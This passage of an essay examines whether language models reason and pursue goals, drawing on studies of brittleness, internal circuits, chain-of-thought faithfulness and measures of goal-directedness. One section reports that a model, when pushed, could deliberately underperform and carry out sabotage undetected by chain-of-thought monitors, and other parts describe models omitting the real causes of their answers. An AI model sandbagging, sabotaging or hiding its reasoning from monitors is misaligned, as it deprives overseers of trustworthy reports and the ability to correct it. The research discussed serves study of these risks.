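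Gemma 4 12B contained both content-sensitive and structure-sensitive heads, and the activity of the content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy better. When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the most content-sensitive heads, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the most structure-sensitive heads reduced this resemblance less than switching off heads at random. They found the same pattern across 15 models.

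This is stronger evidence than matching scores, because the experiment changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. However, removing the content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more than removing the others did, so part of the lost resemblance may reflect general damage. The experiment also didn't intervene on the human participants, so the claim that people rely on pattern matching here too rests on the similarity between their errors and the models'. The past-tense debate shows that this kind of inference calls for caution.

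The most accurate models were less like people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average, because they avoided many mistakes that people make. Gemma 4 12B, the model most like people, scored only 61%. Studdiford and Lupyan could not look inside the two strongest models. They suggest that these models were still matching patterns but had learned abstractions better suited to the task. That may be true, but their experiments on heads don't test it, so the findings about weaker models may not hold for stronger ones.

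Studdiford and Lupyan seem right that if sensitivity to content shows that a model isn't really reasoning, it shows the same about people. One could accept this and say that neither reasons when answering quickly about soup and stoves. But as Studdiford and Lupyan point out, people can also step back and notice their mistakes. A quick answer may therefore not reveal everything a person can do. Someone who can explain what an even number is may still take longer to recognize that 798 is even, or mistake it for odd.

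### The dispute over brittleness

Sceptics about reasoning in language models often point out that models fail when a task is changed slightly. Millière and Buckner mention models that could solve advanced mathematical problems but failed variations on the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. The answer to the original question is that they weigh the same. A model that gives this answer when the weights differ is probably relying on the question's resemblance to the original rather than on the weights stated.

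In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in school word problems, which lowered many models' scores. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered them much further, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. They may have learned that the numbers in such problems usually need to be used. Children learn this too, and a pupil who subtracted the five might be assuming that the teacher wanted that number used.

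Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Shojaee and colleagues, tested models that write long chains of thought. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. The models did well with few disks, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number. Near that point they also began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the correct procedure in the prompt did not help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve such problems.

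Alex Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He argued that the models ran into limits on the length of their answers, since 15 disks need 32,767 moves. Models could write a short program to print the moves when asked for one. He also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models had lost marks for not solving them.

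A later study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025), partly supported each side. When a river-crossing puzzle had a solution, models succeeded even with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But on the Tower of Hanoi, they struggled at around eight disks even when they could work in stages, so the length of the answer wasn't the whole problem.

A collapse in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the right procedure. Suppose a model has the right procedure and makes each move correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others. Its chance of completing a puzzle of N moves correctly is 0.999ᴺ. With no change in the process, that chance falls from about 88% for 7 disks to 36% for 10 and 2% for 12. This explanation also fits the models' failure to benefit from being given the procedure, since instructions don't help much if the difficulty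 is in carrying them out. It fits less well with the models writing less on harder puzzles, which looks more like giving up than accumulating slips.

Success on harder mathematics has to be weighed against these failures. Millière and Buckner note that models increasingly solve advanced competition problems that require a valid step-by-step proof. In 2026, models also solved research-level problems. Such successes are better evidence of reasoning than high scores on school problems, because there may be no similar solution to copy and a proof with many steps leaves little room for luck. They make it very hard to argue that these models only recall answers to familiar questions.

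Mathematicians also combine familiar techniques in new ways and make many attempts until one passes a check, so a model that does this could still be reasoning. If "pattern matching" covers the discovery of a new proof, it is no longer an alternative to reasoning. A sceptic could more reasonably object that ability in one field doesn't guarantee ability in another. Mathematics has clear standards of success, and developers can train models on them directly.

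Success on an unfamiliar problem is generally better evidence of what a system can do than failure on a simple problem is of what it can't. A failure has many possible causes, including misreading, carelessness and an ambiguous question. Failures on simple problems still matter, because they show that a model doesn't apply its best methods everywhere. A user who has seen a model prove a theorem shouldn't assume that it will read a simple question carefully.

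### Tests that separate the explanations

Suppose again that a child says 52 − 27 is 35. The child may be following a faulty rule, such as always taking the smaller digit from the larger. Or the child may know the correct rule and have forgotten, this once, to reduce the 5. Or "35" may have come to mind because it was the answer to a similar sum on yesterday's worksheet. These correspond to three explanations of a model's errors, and they predict different results if we change the conditions:

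| Explanation | New content, same form | Same problem repeated | Room to write out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty rule | The same kind of error returns | The same wrong answer | Little help, since each step follows the bad rule |
| Sound rule, badly executed | Errors depend on length and difficulty | Answers vary and are often right | Often helps |
| Association | Errors change with familiarity | The same answer, unless the wording changes | Helps only if another method takes over |

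No single column is enough to identify the process behind an error. Studdiford and Lupyan showed by retesting people that most human errors weren't random slips, but a faulty rule would also have produced repeated errors, so they needed the swaps of coffee and stew to show that content mattered. Holliday and colleagues found the opposite pattern with nonsense words, which suggests that a rule learned too broadly explains some of the fallacies better than associations between familiar things do. The most useful test problems are those for which the candidate explanations predict different answers, as the two subtraction bugs do for 53 − 27. The problems should also be new to the model, so that it cannot have memorised the answers.

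Error patterns will not always reveal the process behind them. A system may contain a sound general rule that stronger associations sometimes override. Such a system would appear to reason logically when the conclusion was believable and by association when it was not. Millière and Buckner cite evidence of this in language models, where conflicting knowledge stored elsewhere overrides a circuit for solving syllogisms. Researchers who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that the model had no such rule. To find it, they would have to examine and alter the network itself.

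## Evidence from inside the models and from their written reasoning

Researchers who have a copy of a language model can record every number it computes while answering a question, and can change any of those numbers to see how the answer changes. Psychologists can't do this with a child doing subtraction. But the record is hard to interpret because it consists of an enormous quantity of unlabelled numbers. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, which are much easier to read but may not describe what the network did.

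### Decoding information and showing that the network uses it

A network's activations are the numbers its units produce for a particular input. To find out whether they contain some piece of information, researchers often train a probe, a simple program that tries to predict it from the activations. They call this decoding. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model continuing "The keys to the cabinet", which should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. If a probe can use the activations to correctly classify the subject as singular or plural, even in sentences it wasn't trained on, then the activations contain that information.

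A network can carry information that has no effect on its output. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers intervene on it, as Studdiford and Lupyan did with attention heads. For the grammar example, Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues, who erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations. The model then got worse at choosing the verb, so it had been using that information.

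Interventions can also help explain an error. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe reads "plural" from its activations. If shifting the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject as plural. If the probe had read "singular" instead, the error would more likely have arisen in a later step. As Millière and Buckner point out, this diagnosis assumes some theory of what the activations have the function of representing.

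### A network that learned to trace assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on simple programs. In one of their short examples, the lines are a = 1, b = a, d = 2, e = d, c = b and f = e, and the task is to find the value of c. The answer is 1, because c = b, b = a and a = 1, and the other lines are irrelevant. The programs used in training had 16 assignments, with up to four steps between the queried letter and its digit. The network had processed no other kind of text, and it had to answer without writing out any steps.

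The network's accuracy improved in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it was right about 12% of the time, little better than guessing, because it had learned only that the answer was a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the network learned to give the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often worked because long chains of assignments tended to start near the top. Much later, accuracy rose again and eventually passed 99.9% on programs the network had not seen. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same phases.

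Wu and colleagues used the same kind of substitution as Studdiford and Lupyan to find out how the network was now getting its answers. Suppose a program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the network has to give the value of z. They ran the network on a copy of the program with a different digit, say 3, in place of the 8, and inserted activations from that run into the original run at one position in the text and one layer of the network. If the network then answered 3, that position was carrying the value at that layer.

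Repeating this across positions and layers showed the value moving along the chain, from the 8 to the b in "q = b", then to the q in "z = q", and finally to the query. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reused an operation instead of learning a separate one for each depth. Wu and colleagues also identified separate components of the activations for digits and letter names. Swapping only the digit components had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name components had it 87% of the time.

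The network seems to track only the assignments it needs. Wu and colleagues had suspected that it kept a table of every letter's current value, but when they trained probes to read such a table after each line, the best probe recovered the whole table only 8.9% of the time. A failed probe shows that the information isn't available in the form the probe was trained to read. It doesn't show that the network has no systematic method, so decoding alone would have been misleading.

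When the answer was not near the top of the program, this general method let the network follow chains of up to 13 steps, although it had trained on no more than four. But the network also kept its old shortcut. If the answer was on the first line, it usually copied that digit straight to the end without following the chain. This worked for programs of the usual length, but accuracy on these first-line cases dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. The network was therefore systematically wrong about problems that its general method could presumably have solved.

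Whether the network makes inferences depends on the account of inference. Millière and Buckner consider its procedure a clear case of what Shea calls non-content-specific computation, because it works the same way whatever the letters and digits are. The network also seems to meet the minimal standard they draw from Buckner's work, which requires general procedures that are sensitive to structure. They leave open whether it performs bare inferential transitions, which require sentence-like representations and a logical rule built into the system. The separate components for names and digits are some evidence that its representations have parts. The surviving shortcut doesn't rule out such transitions, because a system can contain a rule that something else often prevents it from applying. On Boghossian's account, the network probably infers nothing, because there is no sign that it takes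 "a = 1" to support a conclusion about c.

Wu and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn a general procedure from examples, but they built this network for a single task, so their results don't show that chatbots use such a procedure.

### A circuit for syllogisms, and what interferes with it

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a circuit in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model trained on ordinary text. A circuit is a part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour. The researchers gave the model incomplete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the probabilities it assigned to C, the correct ending, and to B.

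In the circuit that Kim and colleagues found, some early attention heads make the wrong answer, B, more likely because they tend to repeat the first premise. Other heads detect that B has appeared twice, and a head in the middle of the network then lowers B's probability. Later heads carry C to the end of the sentence. The researchers tested the circuit by replacing the activity of chosen heads with an average, which removes the information specific to the problem. The model got worse when they did this to the circuit's heads, but kept its performance when they did it to all the others. The circuit also worked when they replaced the letters with numbers or changed "All … are" to "Each … is".

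The results were different for arguments with real words. The circuit alone was still enough for true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." For false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the circuit was still necessary, but it no longer matched the full model's performance on its own. Kim and colleagues infer that knowledge from training contaminates the reasoning mechanism through other heads. This test is weak evidence of interference, because switching off the other heads should have helped if they only interfered. The result suggests that the model also relies on some of them to reach the right answer.

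Another experiment, which changed the subject of the argument, gives better evidence. The choice between "people" and "blond" should not depend on whether the argument is about pilots. Changing the subject made almost no difference on average when the arguments used letters, but with real words it reduced the model's preference for the correct ending by an average of 0.66, measured roughly as the logarithm of the ratio between the two endings' probabilities. The effect varied widely between arguments, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

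This kind of contamination would explain how a system with a general mechanism can still make systematic errors. Llama 3.2 1B, a newer model in which Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern of activity, completed every argument correctly when the terms were letters. It was right 81% of the time with true premises and 70% with false ones, although all three sets had the same logical form. Not every model shows this effect. Pythia 1B did better with false premises (43%) than with true ones (31%), but did poorly on both.

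Calling what the circuit does a "rule" may also be an overstatement. It passed all of Kim and colleagues' tests for only 4 of the 15 forms of syllogism they examined, the ones on which GPT-2 Medium was most accurate. All 15 forms are valid, so the tests don't show whether the circuit can tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Suppressing a repeated term gives the right ending for "All A are B. All B are C", but it might also lead from "All A are B. All C are B" to the fallacious conclusion that all A are C. The circuit works for many subjects, but Kim and colleagues themselves say that its mechanism differs from an expert's use of abstract rules of inference.

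### Answers built from many shortcuts

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models solve simple sums with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of shortcuts, rather than a general procedure. Individual neurons respond to simple features of a problem and raise the probability of certain answers. One neuron responds to results between 4 and 6. The number tokens it boosts most include "5", "05" and "005", but also some irrelevant ones such as "948". No single neuron works out the sum, but their combined effect can still make the correct answer the most probable. In a simplified example, if some neurons boost answers between 80 and 90 and others boost answers ending in 3, then 83 gets a boost from both groups.

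Millière and Buckner describe a similar finding about Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When researchers altered the activations to flip a piece, the network's next moves became legal for the altered board, so it was using its representation of the board to choose them. Later studies suggested, however, that the network relies on many local rules, some of them conflicting, rather than one consistent procedure. An intervention can therefore show that a network uses some information without showing that it computed that information by a general method.

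If inference requires computation that does not depend on content, a bag of heuristics does not infer, because each heuristic applies to a particular range of cases. It could still be accurate enough to pass most tests, but its errors should differ from those of a faulty general procedure. A child who forgets to carry will make mistakes wherever a sum requires carrying, while a network with a bad heuristic should make mistakes around particular numbers.

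### Content that a model could put into words

More recent research looks for the internal content that a model could report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring the average effect of the model's activations on later outputs across many contexts.

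Gurnee and colleagues argue that a small set of representations is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most of the network's processing is automatic. They compare this with global workspace theory, which gives a similar account of conscious access in the brain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the human case by contrasting deliberately planning a shopping trip with automatically controlling posture.

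The finding matters for reasoning whether or not models are conscious. If it is right, a model's activations can contain content that the model could express but doesn't write down, and researchers can look for this content directly. But because the lens averages over many contexts, it does not by itself show that a concept caused a particular answer. To show that, researchers would have to alter the concept's representation while the model was producing the answer.

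Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the discovery as a reportable subspace in a band of the model's intermediate layers. Their commentary is not fully independent, because they discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their queries.

### Learning from the wrong steps

Millière and Buckner note that writing out a chain of thought lets models solve problems with many dependent steps that they could not solve in a single pass through the network. But the text may not show the model's reasoning directly, and the improvement may not depend on the text containing the right steps.

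Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. They used a standard search algorithm called A\*, which repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance travelled from the start to cell n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The algorithm's record of the cells it explores serves as a chain of thought. Unlike ordinary prose, this record has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether every step is valid.

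They trained small models from scratch in three ways. One model learned from mazes and their solutions alone. Another also received the correct search record for each maze. A third received a search record that belonged to a different maze, followed by the correct solution to the maze in question. They then tested the models on new mazes of the type used in training and on cave-like mazes of an unfamiliar type:

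| Training examples | Familiar type solved | Cave-like mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Solutions with correct records | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Solutions with records from other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The model trained on the wrong records never wrote a valid one, but solved slightly more mazes than the model trained on correct records. Swapping only some of the training records reduced accuracy, which recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the records matters more than correctness.

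Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for correct solutions, did not reliably improve their steps either. In a model trained with correct records on another type of maze, it raised the share of mazes solved from 56% to 89%, but the share of the model's correct solutions with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%.

The intermediate text may still help, since both models that wrote it did far better on familiar mazes than the one that gave only solutions. Writing it allows more computation, and may also let the network store useful information in a form that readers don't recognise. *State over Tokens* supports an explanation of this kind, treating the text as a state that the model builds up and reads back.

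These were small models writing in an artificial notation, so the result may not carry over fully to chatbots that reason in English. However, Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after further training of Qwen3 8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary text. When the model trained on correct records solved a familiar maze, its record was valid 97.7% of the time, so correct steps and correct answers can occur together often, even though a model can learn to produce correct answers without correct steps. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to calling such text a "reasoning trace" at all, because the name suggests that it shows users how the model thinks.

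### Whether the written steps give the real cause

A model can describe valid steps that it didn't use to reach its answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the total while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the units and carrying the one. That method is correct, and the model had probably learned the description from people's explanations, but it was not the method the researchers found.

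In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues studied the reasoning that models write before answering. They showed models several multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always A, then asked a new question. The models often chose A even when it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a related test on models trained to write long chains of thought. They asked each question with and without a hint, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Valmeekam and colleagues criticize studies of this subject for relying on people or other models to interpret ambiguous prose. That criticism applies less here, because comparing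 the two answers shows what caused the switch, and the researchers only have to check whether the text mentions it.

Researchers can alter the written reasoning, as they alter activations, to test whether it affects the answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. The final answer often changed on some tasks and rarely on others. But even text that affects the answer may leave out an important cause. In Turpin's experiment, the argument for option A may well have led the model to choose A, but it omitted the reason the model was arguing for A.

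### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Developers also read chains of thought to detect misconduct. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that this was harder with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

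OpenAI added that most of these findings came from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in text that looks ordinary and unrelated. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

A model can reason without writing its reasoning down, so a chain of thought that contains no relevant reasoning is not evidence that none took place. Wu and colleagues' transformer, for example, followed chains of up to 13 assignments without writing any intermediate steps. The absence of written steps is more informative when a task needs more consecutive steps than the network can carry out in one pass, because the model then has to keep its intermediate results somewhere.

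This limit depends on the architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, and so can do more computation without writing anything. The safety experts it interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models reasoned in ways people could not read at all, though they did not think it necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

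The same uncertainty applies to safety statistics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and not only about the task. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to emphasise that it counts only metagaming that models put into words. A lower count could mean that a model considers its graders less often, or only that it writes about them less.

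## When consistent behaviour is evidence of a goal

What a model writes about its reasons is an uncertain guide to its goals, so people often infer them from its behaviour. But consistently producing a result isn't enough to show that a system has that result as a goal. The hospital's triage program consistently misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and a simple piece of mathematics shows that this consistency alone can't support the conclusion that the program is trying to keep women out of the wards.

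### Every behaviour maximises something

Decision theorists represent what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the more the agent prefers it. An agent maximises utility if nothing else it could have done would have led to a higher number. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behaviour at all meets this condition for some utility function. In its simplest form, the construction takes whatever the system does over its whole history and defines:

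U(history) = 1 if this is the history that the system's behaviour produces; otherwise 0

The system gets 1, and no other behaviour could get more.

A rock lies in a garden for a year, rolls half a metre when a dog bumps it, and then lies still. Its behaviour perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of events and 0 to every other. If the rock had rolled a whole metre, its behaviour would have maximised a different function just as well.

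Suppose the triage program sees two patients, admits the first and sends the second home. This is one of four possible sequences of decisions, and the program maximises a utility function that gives 1 to this sequence and 0 to the other three. A program that made the opposite decisions would maximise a different function. For 100 patients there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁰, and each maximises a function constructed in the same way. The claim that the program maximises some utility function is therefore consistent with any decisions it could have made.

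Shah was responding to people who argued that a superintelligent AI system must pursue goals, and would be dangerous if those goals were even slightly wrong. They relied on coherence arguments, which show that an agent can avoid certain losses only if it acts as though it were maximising expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). For example, someone who will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, a penny to swap coffee for juice and a penny to swap juice for tea can lose threepence and end up with the tea they started with. The people Shah was answering reasoned that a superintelligent system would avoid such losses and must therefore pursue goals.

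This inference fails if utility can depend on whole histories. A robot that constantly twitches maximises some utility function, and so does an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", but neither seems to have a goal. Even the person with the drinks may have enjoyed swapping them. Shah notes that coherence is a stricter requirement if utility depends only on the state of the world at a given time, such as which drink and how much money someone has. But then we need a separate reason to think that the system cares about states and not histories.

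### What coherence can still tell us

A 2019 reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument as sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, tries to supply such a connection. The first of her two points is that evidence doesn't have to rule anything out, so coherence can make some behaviour more probable even if it leaves every behaviour possible.

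Second, she argues that a system can look coherent from outside without being coherent inside. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually values both saving money and having a better membership, and weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change. Similarly, one couple may be sitting in a parked car because they are enjoying a chat, and another because they can't agree where to go. Both cars stay parked for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

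Grace expects systems that resolve such conflicts to become more goal-directed on average, because they stop working against themselves. She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also says the argument may not apply to something that has no preferences. The triage program seems to be such a case, since it has no conflicting preferences and no way to notice or repair any.

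Her first point suggests a better way to use behaviour as evidence, which is to compare how probable it would be under each explanation:

P(behaviour | the system has the goal) ÷ P(behaviour | the system has only a habit)

If a program with the goal of keeping women out would send home the same patients as one that had merely copied the staff, this ratio is 1 and the pattern doesn't favour either explanation. Observing a thousand more patients of the same kind wouldn't change the ratio. Only cases where the two programs would act differently can provide evidence of a goal.

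### Three accounts of having a goal

Those circumstances depend on what a goal is. On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, a system has a goal if treating it as having one is a good way to predict its behaviour. He discusses a case like the rock in "True Believers" (1981). One could describe a lectern as a rational being that wants above all to stay where it is, but this wouldn't help anyone predict anything they couldn't already predict. By contrast, nobody could follow a chess program's millions of calculations by hand, but anyone who assumes it is trying to win can predict that it will usually take an undefended queen.

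Dennett's account rules out the trivial utility function, because we can write that function down only after we know what the system will do. The account is less clear about the triage program. We can predict the program's decisions by assuming that it wants to agree with the staff, but we can predict them equally well without assuming a goal, by saying that it copies the staff.

*AGI safety from first principles* argues that Dennett's approach doesn't explain agency in simpler terms. It also argues that neither Dennett's approach nor another it considers allows for systems that pursue a goal without taking the best actions. A chess beginner may badly want to win and still lose the queen every time. To find such a player's goals, we would have to study how they think as well as which moves they make.

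*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning produces agents but supervised learning does not. Supervised learning corrects each output separately against an example, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a system for how a series of steps turns out. A step can be worth taking only because of what it makes possible later, as when a robot moves away from a door to fetch the key. Reinforcement learning takes this instrumental value into account, so it produces systems that use the effects of their outputs on their later inputs.

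By this criterion the triage program isn't an agent, because training compared each of its decisions with one line of the records, so no decision could be rewarded for its effect on the next patient. Language models are a mixed case. Pretraining is close to supervised learning, since it scores the prediction of each token against a given text. But developers also use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks with many steps, where opening the right file is useful only because it helps to fix a fault later. There is a stronger case for calling a model trained this way an agent than for calling a base model one.

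Other accounts require the system to represent an outcome internally and plan towards it, by predicting what its available actions would lead to and choosing between them by comparing the results with that outcome. Shah accepts that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that a system can store and consult must be fairly simple. The function that gives 1 to one exact history would have to list everything the system will ever do, so it is not simple.

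The three accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Suppose a program learned chess only by copying grandmasters' moves, one position at a time, and now usually wins. For Dennett, it has the goal of winning if that assumption helps us predict its moves. For Butlin, it isn't an agent, because its training never depended on what a move led to. On the third account, we would have to look inside the program, which may have learned to look ahead because doing so helped it predict grandmasters' moves. This account best fits how we use goals to anticipate new behaviour, since a represented aim would explain why a system adapts to obstacles new to both it and its trainers. It is also the hardest to apply, because researchers must find the aim in the network and show that the network uses it.

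### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision between n options, it is:

MEG = max over π\* of the average of [log π\*(decision | what the system observes) − log(1/n)]

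Here π\* is a model of how something with that goal might behave, and the average is over what the system actually does. Systems with the same goal can differ in competence, so there is one π\* for each possible level of success. Each π\* is the most random behaviour that reaches its level, so we assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and competence. The measure uses the π\* that best predicts the system's behaviour. For a series of decisions, we add up the terms from all the decisions.

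In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely, and can smell which. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The model that predicts this best also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so the mouse's score is:

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

The logarithms are natural ones. The same formula gives scores for other mice:

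| The mouse's behaviour | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always turns right | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The mouse that always turns right is consistent but scores 0, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict what it will do. The last mouse scores as highly as the first because the measure counts systematic avoidance as well as pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues note that avoidance could be given a negative score instead.

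They also tried the measure on a simulated agent crossing a 4-by-10 grid beside a cliff. Its score fell towards 0 as they made its moves more random. An optimal agent's score fell when they enlarged the target area, because more ways of moving would then have succeeded. Success at something easy is weak evidence of trying, which is also why a rock lying still is weak evidence that it is trying to.

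The triviality result returns if we choose the wrong variables. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic system gets the highest possible score for goals about its own actions if we allow complicated enough utility functions. For example, the mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 for the goal of turning right. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this result by measuring goals about something other than the system's actions, such as who ends up with the cheese. They say that measuring a language model's goals about the text it produces would not be very informative.

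The score also depends on the circumstances. If the cheese were always on the right, the mouse that always turns right would score 0.69 for getting cheese, without any change in the mouse. Similarly, suppose the symptoms on the form determine what a hospital's staff would decide, and the triage program agrees with its own hospital's staff about 95% of patients. It then scores 0.49 for the goal of agreeing with the staff. If the managers move it to a hospital where it agrees with the staff about only 70% of patients, the same program scores 0.08. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that we might tell true goals from spurious ones by changing a system's situation, since a true goal should continue to predict its behaviour when conditions change.

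Systematic error causes a further difficulty, because the measure's models of behaviour can fall short of a goal only by being partly random. A walker who wants to reach the station but has a map printed the wrong way round will turn away from it at every junction. She gets the same score as a walker who is determined to avoid the station, and this would still be true if avoidance counted as negative. To find out what she wants, we would need to know what she believes or see what she does when someone corrects the map.

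### Objections to measuring goals

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their objections concern extreme cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching hard for cheese can't do better or worse than one wandering. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, nobody can tell from its path whether it wanted to be swallowed. MEG gives 0 when the system can't affect the outcome, but they point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

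This is a fair criticism of anyone who reads a score of 0 as proof that a system has no goal, but MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide. They accept that a system may have goals even when there is no evidence of them. A person locked in a cell may want to leave, but we wouldn't expect to learn this by recording which rooms they visit. In a review of research on agency, Liljeholm (2021) recommends instrumental divergence as an index of agency. Instrumental divergence is roughly how much the available actions differ in their outcomes. It is zero for the black hole, so a behavioural test can't reveal anything there.

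Their objection about granularity is more serious. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. One can always describe a goal in more detail, and the behaviour seen so far may fit both versions. Rajcic and Søgaard find the same problem in methods that examine a system's internals. They discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether it was trained with a sparse or a dense loss function, on the view that sparsity corresponds to goal-directedness. Such a classifier might detect that a model is goal-directed without showing which of two similar goals it has.

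Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that the measure can cope with several agents. Suppose two mice are competing for cheese, and the first sees the second move away from it. The second mouse may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, so the first mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the second is thinking. The causal diagram then contains a loop, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. This matters for AI systems that work with people or other systems, but it is a problem with calculation and doesn't show that there are no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard say that a failure to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

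They conclude that such a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and they recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. They are right that the answer depends on which goals and variables the investigator chooses, but that doesn't make every answer equally good. Once we have chosen to ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, we can swap the piece for another and see whether the mouse still goes for the new one.

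### Tests that separate goals from habits

Imagine a cleaning robot in an office. Every evening at six a bell rings, and the robot drives down the corridor, turns left and stops at its charging dock. It may have the goal of charging its battery, or only a fixed habit of making those movements when it hears the bell. Months of evenings like this would not tell us which, but three changes would:

| Change | If the robot has the goal of charging | If it has only the habit |
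|---|---|---|
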